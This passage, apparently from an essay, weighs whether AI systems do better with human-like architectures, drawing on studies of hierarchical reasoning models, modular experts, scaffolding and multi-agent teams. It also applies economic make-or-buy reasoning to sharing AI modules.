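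The grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, so it had done more than rediscover human chess, and its ideas were probably not wholly alien. Schut and colleagues conclude that its knowledge may go beyond what people know but not beyond what they can understand. However, four players are a small sample, and the concepts they could learn may not be typical of everything in the network.

AlphaZero is only a partial control because people invented chess and designed the program. Still, it had no human players to imitate, so any ideas it shares with them probably come from the game. This supports Minsky's expectation that different minds will find similar ideas when they face the same problem. But AlphaZero searches far more positions than a grandmaster could consider, so it learned some of the same ideas without thinking in the same way.

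### What training cannot change

Networks with different layouts can match the brain about equally well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared several designs as models of the human inferotemporal cortex. Once the researchers had trained the networks and adjusted the weight given to each feature, all the designs matched the cortex about equally well. The adjustment more than doubled the match. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a network's layout resembles the brain's, and it can hide differences in which features matter most.

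Han and colleagues' experiments, like Gurnee and colleagues', come closer to cognitive architecture because they examine which parts do what and how information passes between them. But training can rearrange the work only within a layout that engineers have fixed. Standard language models, for instance, stop adjusting their connections when training ends. Dehaene and Naccache list the lack of an enduring memory for events among Claude's main differences from people. Training could not have given the model a memory that keeps learning afterwards, because its designers had not provided for one, so its absence is not evidence that it would be useless. Engineers would have to build one and compare the results to find out whether it helps.

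## Do machines do better when they are designed like minds?

Engineers have built several systems with human-like parts, and comparing these with simpler systems is the most direct way to find out whether the parts help. People in AI have long disagreed about whether they would.

### The argument over built-in structure

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made the best-known recent case for human-like design in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One of their examples is Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A person with about two hours of practice scored more than ten times as much as DQN, a network that had played for over 900 hours. Lake and colleagues say people do better because they already know roughly how objects and other agents behave, look for causes, and recombine old ideas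 into new ones. They think machines need these abilities too, though they don't insist that engineers build them in by hand.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a very different conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers working on chess, Go, speech and vision kept building their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. For example, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of positions. Sutton recommends search and learning because both keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

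Sutton's lesson is about how to do research while the price of computation falls, so we can't infer from it which design is most efficient on a fixed budget. Suppose a design with built-in structure scores 40 points and gains 5 each time its computation doubles, while a general design scores 20 and gains 10. The general design catches up after four doublings, a sixteenfold increase in computation, and then does better. Lake and colleagues could therefore be right that built-in structure helps when data or hardware is limited, and Sutton could still be right that general methods do better over the following decade. A general method might also learn a human-like organisation without anyone designing it, as some language models partly have, so the Bitter Lesson is an objection more to building in that organisation than to the organisation itself.

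Several recent authors nevertheless want designers to settle the architecture first. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models' shortcomings are architectural and that scaling alone gives diminishing returns. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi, 2025) proposes a conceptual framework for a system with attention, several kinds of memory and a loop between perception and action. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) proposes five differently built modules, including an executive gate modelled on the basal ganglia and a transformer that serves only as memory for events. These papers offer designs that someone might test, but they don't show how well the designs would work.

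Seol's best evidence is the convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. It learned to recognise images well from a fraction of the data that later designs required. Transformers lack this assumption, but they matched or overtook convolutional networks once they had enough images. Much as in the invented example, the assumption reduced the amount of data needed but did not raise the limit on performance.

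Researchers who doubt the value of scale need not favor human-like design either. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) complains that a large transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. He wants systems that choose their own structure and need no settings from a human designer, but concedes that none exists yet.

### A planner and a worker

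The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a more useful test because it is a working system that other researchers have examined in detail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, were inspired by the brain, where some slower regions guide faster ones. HRM has a slow module intended for planning and a fast one intended for detailed work.

1. An input network turns the puzzle into lists of numbers.
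2. The fast module updates its state several times. Each update uses its previous state, the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
3. The slow module updates its own state once, using the fast module's result.
4. After a few such cycles, an output network reads the answer from the slow module's state.

Each cycle updates the fast state L several times with L ← f(L, H, x), where H is the slow state and x is the puzzle, and then updates H once with H ← g(H, L). The puzzle experiments used two cycles with two fast updates each, so the order was fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow.

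Ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle into a stable state early, after which further steps change little. HRM addresses this by giving the fast module a new context with each slow update, so it has more to work out. An outer loop then runs the whole process again from where it stopped, up to 16 times. During training, HRM is corrected after every run and learns when to stop.

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle gives two or three pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM has only 27 million parameters (connection strengths) and trained on about 1,000 examples, plus altered copies of them. It scored 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, and 21.0 per cent for a transformer of HRM's size. However,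 this transformer lacked both the two modules and the adaptive outer loop, so the comparison couldn't show which was responsible for HRM's higher score.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a mouse's cortex, where activity varies in more independent ways in higher regions than in lower ones. They measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²),

where each λ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. If activity varies equally in four directions, the ratio is 4²/4 = 4, but if all the variation is in one direction, it is 1. After training, the slow module had a ratio of about 90 and the fast one about 30. The difference came from training, because the two modules of an untrained copy had nearly equal ratios. The threefold difference is somewhat larger than the mouse's, which was about 2.25. Wang and colleagues think that HRM has found an organising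 principle the brain also uses, but they stress that the evidence is only correlational. Removing parts of the model is a better way to find out what they contribute.

### What produced HRM's score?

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports ARC Prize's tests of HRM. ARC Prize first used hidden puzzles that nobody outside the organisation could have trained on. HRM scored 32 per cent on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

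ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and left everything else unchanged, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The outer loop had a much larger effect. One round of refinement raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight runs in all doubled it.

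The loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with many rounds of refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had to answer in a single run. Repeatedly correcting an answer is a general method that works with many kinds of network, though it may sound like human deliberation. Sutton would probably see this result as support for his view. It counts particularly against the human-like design because HRM had few training examples, which is when built-in structure should help most.

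HRM trained on the example pairs from the same 400 tasks used to test it, though not on the test answers. At test time it received only the new grid and a code identifying the task, so it could not attempt a task whose code was not in its training data. A person can read the examples for an unfamiliar puzzle and try to solve it. HRM's small training set is therefore weak evidence that human-like organisation lets a machine learn from little data as people do.

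In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module from HRM, replacing the model's two four-layer modules with one eight-layer module. This version performed about as well and took 1 hour 48 minutes to run instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (2025), by Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplified the design further and dropped the biological rationale. It introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets HRM's slow state as the current answer and its fast state as the intermediate reasoning. TRM uses a single two-layer network to update both. It revises the reasoning six times, then the answer once, and repeats this three times before the outer loop begins again.

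| Model | Network parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, direct answer | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% | 85.3% |

The models were trained on the same kinds of data, but with different methods. To check that TRM's higher score wasn't simply due to running for longer, Jolicoeur-Martineau compared the two on Sudoku at similar depths (the number of layers a puzzle passes through in each run of the outer loop). HRM scored 61.6 per cent at a depth of 48, and TRM scored 87.4 per cent at a depth of 42.

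Using one network instead of two raised TRM's Sudoku score from 82.4 to 87.4 per cent and halved its parameters. A change in training made a much larger difference. When a network makes a mistake, the usual method traces the error back through every step to find which connections to adjust. HRM traces it through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues chose this shortcut partly to save memory and partly because they thought the full method biologically implausible. TRM traces errors through a whole cycle of updates, and without this change it would have scored only 56.5 per cent. Avoiding the full method, partly because brains probably don't use it, seems to have made HRM much less accurate.

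TRM uses more parameters on ARC-AGI than its stated count. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, point out that HRM and TRM also learn a large table of numbers for the task codes. The table has about 449 million parameters, which brings the totals to 476 million for HRM and 456 million for TRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solved no puzzles when researchers replaced the correct code with a blank or random one. Voting among TRM's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle raised its score by 10.75 points.

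Larger general models scored higher even then. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 66.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. She gives its size as 1.7 trillion parameters, over 3,000 times TRM's total even with the table included. Which is more efficient depends on whether a buyer only needs to solve grid puzzles or also wants the other things a language model can do.

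### Is there any use for two speeds?

TRM keeps part of HRM's design, in that it still updates its working more often than its answer. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM only one state, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 71.9 per cent. Splitting the working into several states also reduced the score, to 77.6 per cent. She argues that a model needs to store both its current answer and how it got there, and gains nothing from dividing its memory further.

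Four groups published further tests in 2026. Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with simpler recurrent networks in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. Neri and colleagues added an intermediate state to HRM, TRM and a third model. Sang-Il Han applied the two-speed design to language in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda replaced TRM's two states with one in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*.

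| Test | Task | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and Kang | Sudoku | Data, and roughly parameters | One-state networks about level with HRM |
| Neri and colleagues | ARC-AGI-1 | Parameters | No consistent benefit from an extra state |
| Sang-Il Han | Predicting text | Parameters | Two speeds far better than one |
| Glass and colleagues | Sudoku, other pencil puzzles, mazes | Data, parameters and computation | One state better on the first two, level on mazes |

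Sang-Il Han's result is the main evidence for the hierarchy. His one-speed model had an average error of about 7.6 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 2,000 equally likely next tokens. The two-speed model's error was 4.18 nats, equivalent to about 65 tokens. But the one-speed model did so badly that it may have failed to train properly, even though Han tried several settings. Under equal settings, a two-speed model did slightly worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer, though it needed less storage. The hierarchy may therefore be useful mainly in designs that save storage by reusing layers.

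Neri and colleagues' result is inconclusive for a different reason. They trained on a single graphics chip, with far less compute than the published models used, and every model solved almost none of the puzzles. With scores that low, a benefit from the extra state could easily go unnoticed.

Rodrigues and Kang also disabled each of HRM's states to see what it did. On Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, and freezing the fast state made almost no difference. On mazes, the fast state held the partly finished route. The names "planner" and "worker" therefore describe what the designers intended better than what the modules learned to do.

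Glass and colleagues ran the fairest comparison. Each number in their model's state is a running average,

s ← (1 − a)s + a × (new output),

and a differs from one number to another. When a is 1, the number keeps only the latest output. When a is 1/49, it changes slowly, and an output from 30 updates ago still has 54 per cent of its original weight. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers.

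This design has one state and one update rule, but it still works at several speeds. Glass and colleagues argue that the numbers that change slowly stop the network from memorising its training puzzles. A plain one-state model got over 99 per cent of its training puzzles right but at most 57.4 per cent of new ones. If they are right, working at different speeds helps for a reason unrelated to neurons, and it could help any machine that learns from few examples. At least on these puzzles, a machine doesn't need separate planning and working modules to get that benefit.

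### Experts, spikes and lasting memory

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tested human-like specialisation more directly in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025). They divided the layers of a trained language model into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, to match four networks in the brain, and then trained each expert for its role. The resulting model matched or outperformed comparable models on reasoning tests, and disabling an expert mainly harmed the abilities it was trained for.

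The budgets were roughly comparable, but the experts came from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, so the experiment tested a late change to an existing model rather than a brain-like architecture trained from the start. The results suggest that dividing a model along human lines needn't make it worse, and the division makes the model easier to inspect and steer. Researchers would have to compare the human division with many other ways of choosing four experts to show that it is the best.

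Spiking models copy the way neurons signal. *SpikingBrain* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reported that its language models performed about as well as open transformers after training on only 150 billion tokens. The training budgets were not comparable, because the researchers made the smaller model by converting a transformer that had already learned from trillions of tokens. The smaller model also began responding to very long texts over 100 times faster than a transformer, but most of that gain came from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes.

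Adding a lasting memory has produced better evidence. Titans, a design Google researchers introduced in 2024, keeps learning after training, unlike a standard language model. Its memory module changes its connections as it reads and stores surprising information more strongly. Titans outperformed transformers and several recurrent designs that had the same number of parameters and were trained on the same amount of text. The models were small, with at most 760 million parameters. In an independent reimplementation, *Titans Revisited* (2025), Titans did not always beat established designs, but its memory module consistently improved on attention alone.

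This supports the third feature of human-like organisation, separate memory systems that keep learning. The support is modest because a machine could instead store its memories in a text file and consult them when needed, without a second learning system inside it.

### Agents built around a language model

Many current AI agents get their human-like parts from ordinary software placed around a language model. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths, describes such agents using a framework called CoALA, which borrows from older cognitive architectures such as Soar. In CoALA, an agent has a working memory for the current task and long-term memories for events, facts and skills. It can act on the outside world or on itself, for example by retrieving a memory or reasoning about what it knows. It repeatedly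 proposes actions, evaluates them, chooses one and carries it out.

An agent booking a train might retrieve the user's usual route from long-term memory, put today's timetable in working memory, compare two trains and buy a ticket. Language models supply most of the intelligence at each step, while the surrounding software, called scaffolding, controls their input and the next step. CoALA is a way of describing and designing agents, so it does not claim that this arrangement outperforms all others.

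Scaffolding can help. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's list, custom systems built around Grok 4 scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 66.7 and 16.0 per cent for Grok 4 alone. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the organisation and how much from using the model more often. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" because so many successful systems worked by repeatedly improving an answer.

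Better models need less of some kinds of scaffolding. In 2024, SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, gave language models special tools for viewing and editing files. A year later its developers released a version of about 100 lines of code that gives a model little more than a command line. It fixed about 65 per cent of the bugs in a widely used test, and the developers concluded that newer models no longer needed much of the earlier scaffolding.

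In 2026, OpenAI found that memory still made a large difference when it let its models keep their earlier reasoning in the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model can learn to plan or edit files by itself, which makes instructions for doing so unnecessary, but it cannot use information that the surrounding software has discarded. External memory may therefore remain useful for longer than external planning, though this is a prediction from a few cases. If it is right, the best agents will keep separate memory systems, as humans do, while a single general network takes over more of the executive control.

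### Did the simpler designs win because they suit today's chips?

Defenders of brain-like designs can reply that the competition is unfair. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. For example, researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks decades before graphics chips, developed for video games, made large networks practical. Seol applies the argument to transformers, which he thinks became the default because graphics chips are good at multiplying large blocks of numbers.

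This reply is strong for spiking networks, which save much less energy on a graphics chip than on a neuromorphic one. Their energy use today is therefore poor evidence about which design would be best on suitable chips.

The reply is much weaker for HRM. Both of HRM's modules consist of transformer layers, so they suit graphics chips about as well as the simpler designs do. TRM didn't have a large investment behind it either. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained each Sudoku model on one graphics chip, generally in less than 36 hours. Different hardware might change how long each model takes or how much electricity it uses, but it wouldn't change how many puzzles each model solves after the same number of operations.

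TRM's success shows that HRM is not the optimal design for these puzzles. It is much weaker evidence against the general-optimum hypothesis, because HRM copies very little of the brain. Wang and colleagues say that its modules are conceptual abstractions that don't correspond to particular brain rhythms. HRM also has no lasting memory of events and can do only one narrow kind of task at a time. A design closer to the human mind might do better on a wide range of tasks, where coordinating many skills would matter more.

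To support the general-optimum hypothesis, a human-like design would have to beat simpler designs on the same budget and keep its lead as the budget grew. The hardware lottery is a reason to keep looking for designs that could do this, but it doesn't make them more likely to be human-like, because bad luck with hardware could have held back any unfamiliar design, including those that resemble neither a brain nor a transformer.

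## Must abilities be bundled in one mind, or can they be supplied separately?

HRM and the simpler designs that later outperformed it keep all their parts inside one system, as a person does. A machine could instead get some of its abilities from outside. In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, for example, uploads buy time on an arithmetic module. Bostrom concedes that this would work badly if mathematics, language and executive modules had to be tailored to one another. Nobody could test whether they do when he wrote this in 2004, but engineers have since joined many separately trained networks and can compare them with networks whose parts were trained together.

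A bad fit doesn't rule out outsourcing, though. People buy ready-made suits, which fit less well than tailored ones, because they are much cheaper. So we need to know how much we save by sharing a module as well as how much performance we lose.

### Making and buying

In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying each piece of work on the market has costs beyond the price of the work. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and agree a contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this by making one general agreement with each employee and then giving instructions. But managers make more mistakes as they take on more, so Coase argued that a firm expands only until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

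A mind that can rent modules faces a similar choice. Suppose, for illustration, that owning an arithmetic module costs 1 unit per hour and its owner uses it 2 per cent of the time. If the module is instead shared and busy 80 per cent of the time, this user's share of the cost is 0.02/0.8 = 0.025 units per hour. Renting therefore saves 0.975 units per hour, before counting the cost of dealing with an outside supplier. At 10 calls an hour, renting is cheaper as long as that extra cost is less than 0.0975 units per call. If describing the problem and paying for the answer costs 0.01 units per call, owning is cheaper only if mismatch between the modules adds more than 0.0875 units per call.

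In general, buying is cheaper if

t + m < (c/n)(1 − u/b),

where t is the cost of making a call, m is the cost of mismatch per call, c is the hourly cost of owning the module, n is the number of calls per hour, u is the share of the time the user needs the module, and b is the share of the time a shared one is busy. Invented figures for all three of Bostrom's modules, with c = 1 and b = 0.8, give very different answers.

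| Module | Share of time in use | Calls per hour | Most a call can cost before owning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2% | 10 | 0.0975 |
| Language | 60% | 600 | 0.0004 |
| Executive | 100% | Any number | Owning is always cheaper |

An executive module that works constantly has no idle time to share, and a user who rented a shared one would also have to pay for the 20 per cent of the time it is idle. The best arrangement might therefore be to own some modules and rent others. But the example assumes that owned and rented modules work equally well. Bostrom's uploads hire executive modules that manage their affairs better than the uploads could themselves, which could justify a higher price.

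The example also assumes that an owned module costs as much when idle as when working. This is true of a salaried accountant, but idle software uses only storage. If an hour of running the module costs 1 and an idle hour costs 0.01, owning becomes cheaper once a call costs more than about 0.001, rather than 0.0975. At 0.01 per call, owning would then be cheaper even if the outside module fitted perfectly. Bostrom lists copying among the changes that could make human-like minds obsolete, but cheap copying can favour bundling, because everyone can keep a copy of every module. Sharing is more attractive if the module is so large that it occupies expensive memory even when idle, or if its maker refuses to sell copies.

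Copying a module can also shorten the wait when many users share it. If they share a single module that is busy 80 per cent of the time, and calls arrive at random, the average wait is four times the average length of a job, according to a standard queueing formula. Our user's jobs take 7.2 seconds each, so the wait would be about 29 seconds if other users' jobs were similar. A large pool of identical modules could be just as busy with almost no waiting.

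It is also uncertain whether faster links would favour bundling or separate supply. Coase observed in a footnote that inventions such as the telephone lower the cost of organising work inside a firm as well as the cost of buying it from others, so they could make firms larger or smaller. Similarly, high-bandwidth links might help a bundled mind coordinate its own parts as much as they help it use parts supplied by others.

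Oliver Williamson, an economist who developed Coase's theory, added a cost that applies especially to tailoring. A supplier who adapts equipment to one customer can't easily use it for anyone else, and the customer can't easily replace the supplier, so each can threaten to leave unless it gets a better price. Williamson argued that firms therefore tend to bring such work in-house. A mathematics module adapted to one buyer's language module would create a milder version of this problem, because its maker could keep an unadapted copy to sell to others.

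### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, takes outsourcing much further. He argues that general intelligence could consist of many services, such as translation, engineering design and planning. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new services for tasks that the existing ones couldn't do. Together, they could do anything a general mind can do, even if none of them resembled a mind.

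Drexler also separates learning from doing, which people cannot do. A human driver learns by driving and keeps what she learns. A developer of self-driving cars can collect the experience of the whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, train a better version and send it to every car, so no car needs its own machinery for learning. This is an argument against making the same individual both perform and learn throughout its life, as humans do.

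His example of translation shows that a service with a narrow job may need much of what a general mind knows. A translator could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all these subjects. If most services need the same knowledge, it may be cheaper to train one model on all of it and use it for everything. This is roughly what has happened since 2019. General language models now translate, summarise and write code, tasks for which companies used to use separate systems.

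Drexler's theory describes what systems do and leaves open how they work inside, so it allows for one general model that supplies a hundred services. The theory is a reason to doubt that general intelligence requires a single agent pursuing its own goals, but we can't infer from it whether engineers should train the abilities separately or together.

### Joining parts that learned separately

In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues connected image-recognition networks to a language model that had learned only from text. The image networks and the language model used different internal formats, but the researchers left them all unchanged and trained only a linear map between them. This map was a fixed set of multiplications and additions that converted the numbers representing an image into numbers the language model could process as if they were words. The language model could then caption pictures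 and answer questions about them, with results competitive with those of a system whose makers had adjusted both parts.

How well the networks fitted together depended on their training data. An image network trained without language could convey that an animal was large, but was worse at conveying whether it was a hippopotamus or an elephant. Networks trained with labels or captions did better. Human language seems to have acted as the kind of common standard that Bostrom expected modules to need.

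Mathematics offers a test closer to his own example. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine that deduces everything it can from a diagram. When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point or line. On 30 olympiad problems, the results were:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
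| Engine with a language model trained for the purpose | 25 |

GPT-4, a general language model, barely helped, while a language model tailored to the engine by training on 100 million computer-generated examples made the system about as good as an average gold medallist. Tailoring therefore mattered a great deal, although GPT-4 was much weaker at mathematics than later models and might have made poor suggestions with any engine. Only the language model was tailored. The engine stayed the same, so a standard engine could in principle serve many different language models.

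AlphaProof, announced later that year, pairs a language model with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean doesn't need to be tailored to the model, because it applies the same rules to every proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. However, people first had to translate the problems from ordinary language into the formal language the systems required. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language. The well-matched pair of specialized systems therefore led only briefly, though nobody compared the two approaches on equal budgets.

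The most direct test of tailoring uses a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains several alternative networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Its output is

y = sum of wᵢ × Mᵢ(x) over the chosen experts,

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and wᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. If the router chooses a mathematics expert with weight 0.7 and a general one with weight 0.3, the result is 70 per cent of the first expert's output plus 30 per cent of the second's.

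Developers usually train the router and all the experts together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for organisations to train experts separately, without sharing their data. Each organisation starts with a copy of the same public model and trains a new expert on its own data alongside the public expert, which stays fixed. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public expert, the new experts can also work with one another.

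In a trial with four experts (public text, mathematics, code and educational text), the average scores over 24 tasks were:

| Model | All tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Separate experts, no training to coordinate | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| Separate experts, trained to coordinate | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| The same, with router then tuned on public data | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Experts trained together, equal computation but half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 |
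| Experts trained together, equal data but twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Bostrom was right that parts need to fit together, since simply combining the experts gained only about 2 points over the public model. But each expert only had to fit a common standard, and was trained without the others. Experts trained this way did no worse than a jointly trained model given the same amount of computation. They scored 3.7 points lower than one given the same data, though that model also had twice as much computation.

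The mathematics expert on its own scored 50.4 in mathematics but only 46.3 on a set of reading and factual questions, where the public model scored 58.8. The combined model scored 50.7 and 59.8, so it gained the mathematical skill without losing the public model's ability to answer the other questions. In a larger version with eight experts, Shi and colleagues could also remove the news expert with little effect on anything except news writing.

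However, these experts were all developed from one model, so they are less independent than models from rival companies would be. They also share that model's attention layers, and none of them sets goals. The router chooses which expert works on what, but it does much less than Bostrom's executive module would. Running several experts at once also uses more computation. A three-expert version built on a stronger public model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model given the same training budget, but used 2.5 times as much computation to answer.

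### Training the parts together

Parts that learn together can adapt to one another. Mustafa Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch to test whether a model that handles images and text needs a separate part for vision. Some had a dedicated image network, and others used a single network for both. The single-network models did at least as well, with an advantage at small sizes, and were more efficient to train. When the researchers added experts, the model learned by itself to use different connections for images and text.

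This result favours a single network over a dedicated vision part, but it doesn't show whether the parts should be trained separately, because even the models with a dedicated image network had all their parts trained together. Joint training may produce a better model, but a company that already has a good vision network and a good language model can connect them for far less than it would spend on training a new model from scratch, so connecting them may still be better value.

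Training one model on several kinds of data can also make it learn each less well than a specialised model would. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code, and found that different kinds sometimes competed for a model's capacity. The competition diminished as models and datasets grew, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on both speech and text outperformed separate models for the two. Bundling may therefore suit large systems better than small ones.

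The experts in jointly trained models are not necessarily modules in Bostrom's sense. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious experts for particular subjects. The router's choices depended more on syntax, so nobody could remove a mathematics expert from Mixtral and sell it separately. Joint training spreads an ability over many parts unless something favors keeping it in one place.

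A mixture of experts nevertheless reduces the computation needed to bundle abilities in one model. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5 per cent, for each token. The rest take up memory but require no computation for that token. A company can serve thousands of users from one such model, so parts that one user doesn't need are available to another. Abilities can therefore be both bundled and shared, which the choice between owning and renting leaves out.

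### One agent or several?

Engineers can also divide work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and memory of the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a program combines their results. Centralised teams have an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debate. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let the agents talk to one another. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, keeping the tools and prompts the same and the budgets similar.

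| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to one agent's score and average −0.3 per cent. Teams did well when they could split a task into independent parts. To analyse a company, for example, one agent could read its official filings while another followed the news and a third assessed its operations. Crafting a wall from six blocks of stone, by contrast, takes three short steps, each depending on the last. A single agent could do all of it in one go, but teams assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, then used up their budget discussing the task.

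Teams of language models lose information because each agent has to compress what it knows into messages, whereas a single agent can consult everything it has seen. Coordination work also grows quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of reasoning turns per task. It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with about 7 for one agent, though they did not test teams as large as ten.

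These agents communicate in text. Kim and colleagues point out that the results could change if agents shared their internal activity directly, much like the high-bandwidth link Bostrom imagines between brains. The experiments show how well teams work when they communicate in text, but they are much weaker evidence about what teams could do with a higher-bandwidth connection.

The agents were also mostly copies of the same model, so the experiments tested how to divide work more than how to combine specialised skills. In one set of web research trials, Kim and colleagues did mix strong and weak models. Centralised teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, so the workers' quality mattered more than the orchestrator's, at least for that task.

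Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time. The evidence for this threshold is weak, because it depends on a statistical interaction that was no longer significant once they accounted for results from the same benchmark not being independent.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. A simulated customer dealt with either a single agent or a team of three copies of the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule most clearly predicted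 a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

Much of the trouble arose because the orchestrator planned changes to the database but couldn't see the definitions of the tools for making them, which only the database agent had. Yang and Shi found that the database agent carried out only 25 per cent of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written. Another 13 per cent named a tool that didn't exist, and 19 per cent used the wrong names for the details a tool required. The system corrected these orders, but it refused or diverted 41 per cent of the total.

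This is almost exactly Bostrom's worry about an executive module that doesn't fit the others. But the orchestrator and the database agent were identical networks, so the mismatch came from the different information they had, not from their training. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the tool definitions in a small follow-up test, the share of orders carried out as written rose to 72 per cent (13 of 18). They did not repeat the main experiment with this change, so the large losses it found in a badly connected team may not apply to better connected ones.

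Such failures are common. Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) read records of several popular multi-agent systems and identified 14 ways in which they fail. They grouped these into poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Most human organisations have the same problems. A single mind avoids misunderstandings between colleagues, but it can still misread a task or fail to check its work.

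### Many copies of one general model

Developers who divide up work today mostly run many copies of a general model. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at a time in September 2026. Such an agent may fix software in the morning and read papers in the afternoon, and each copy has all of its model's abilities for either job. Its specialisation comes from its instructions and the files it can access.

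Copies of one model have some practical advantages over specialised modules. The developer pays for only one training run. Any copy can do any job, so none has to wait for work that suits it. The copies have also learned to read and write in the same way, so they can communicate without translation, although Yang and Shi's experiment shows that they still need the same information.

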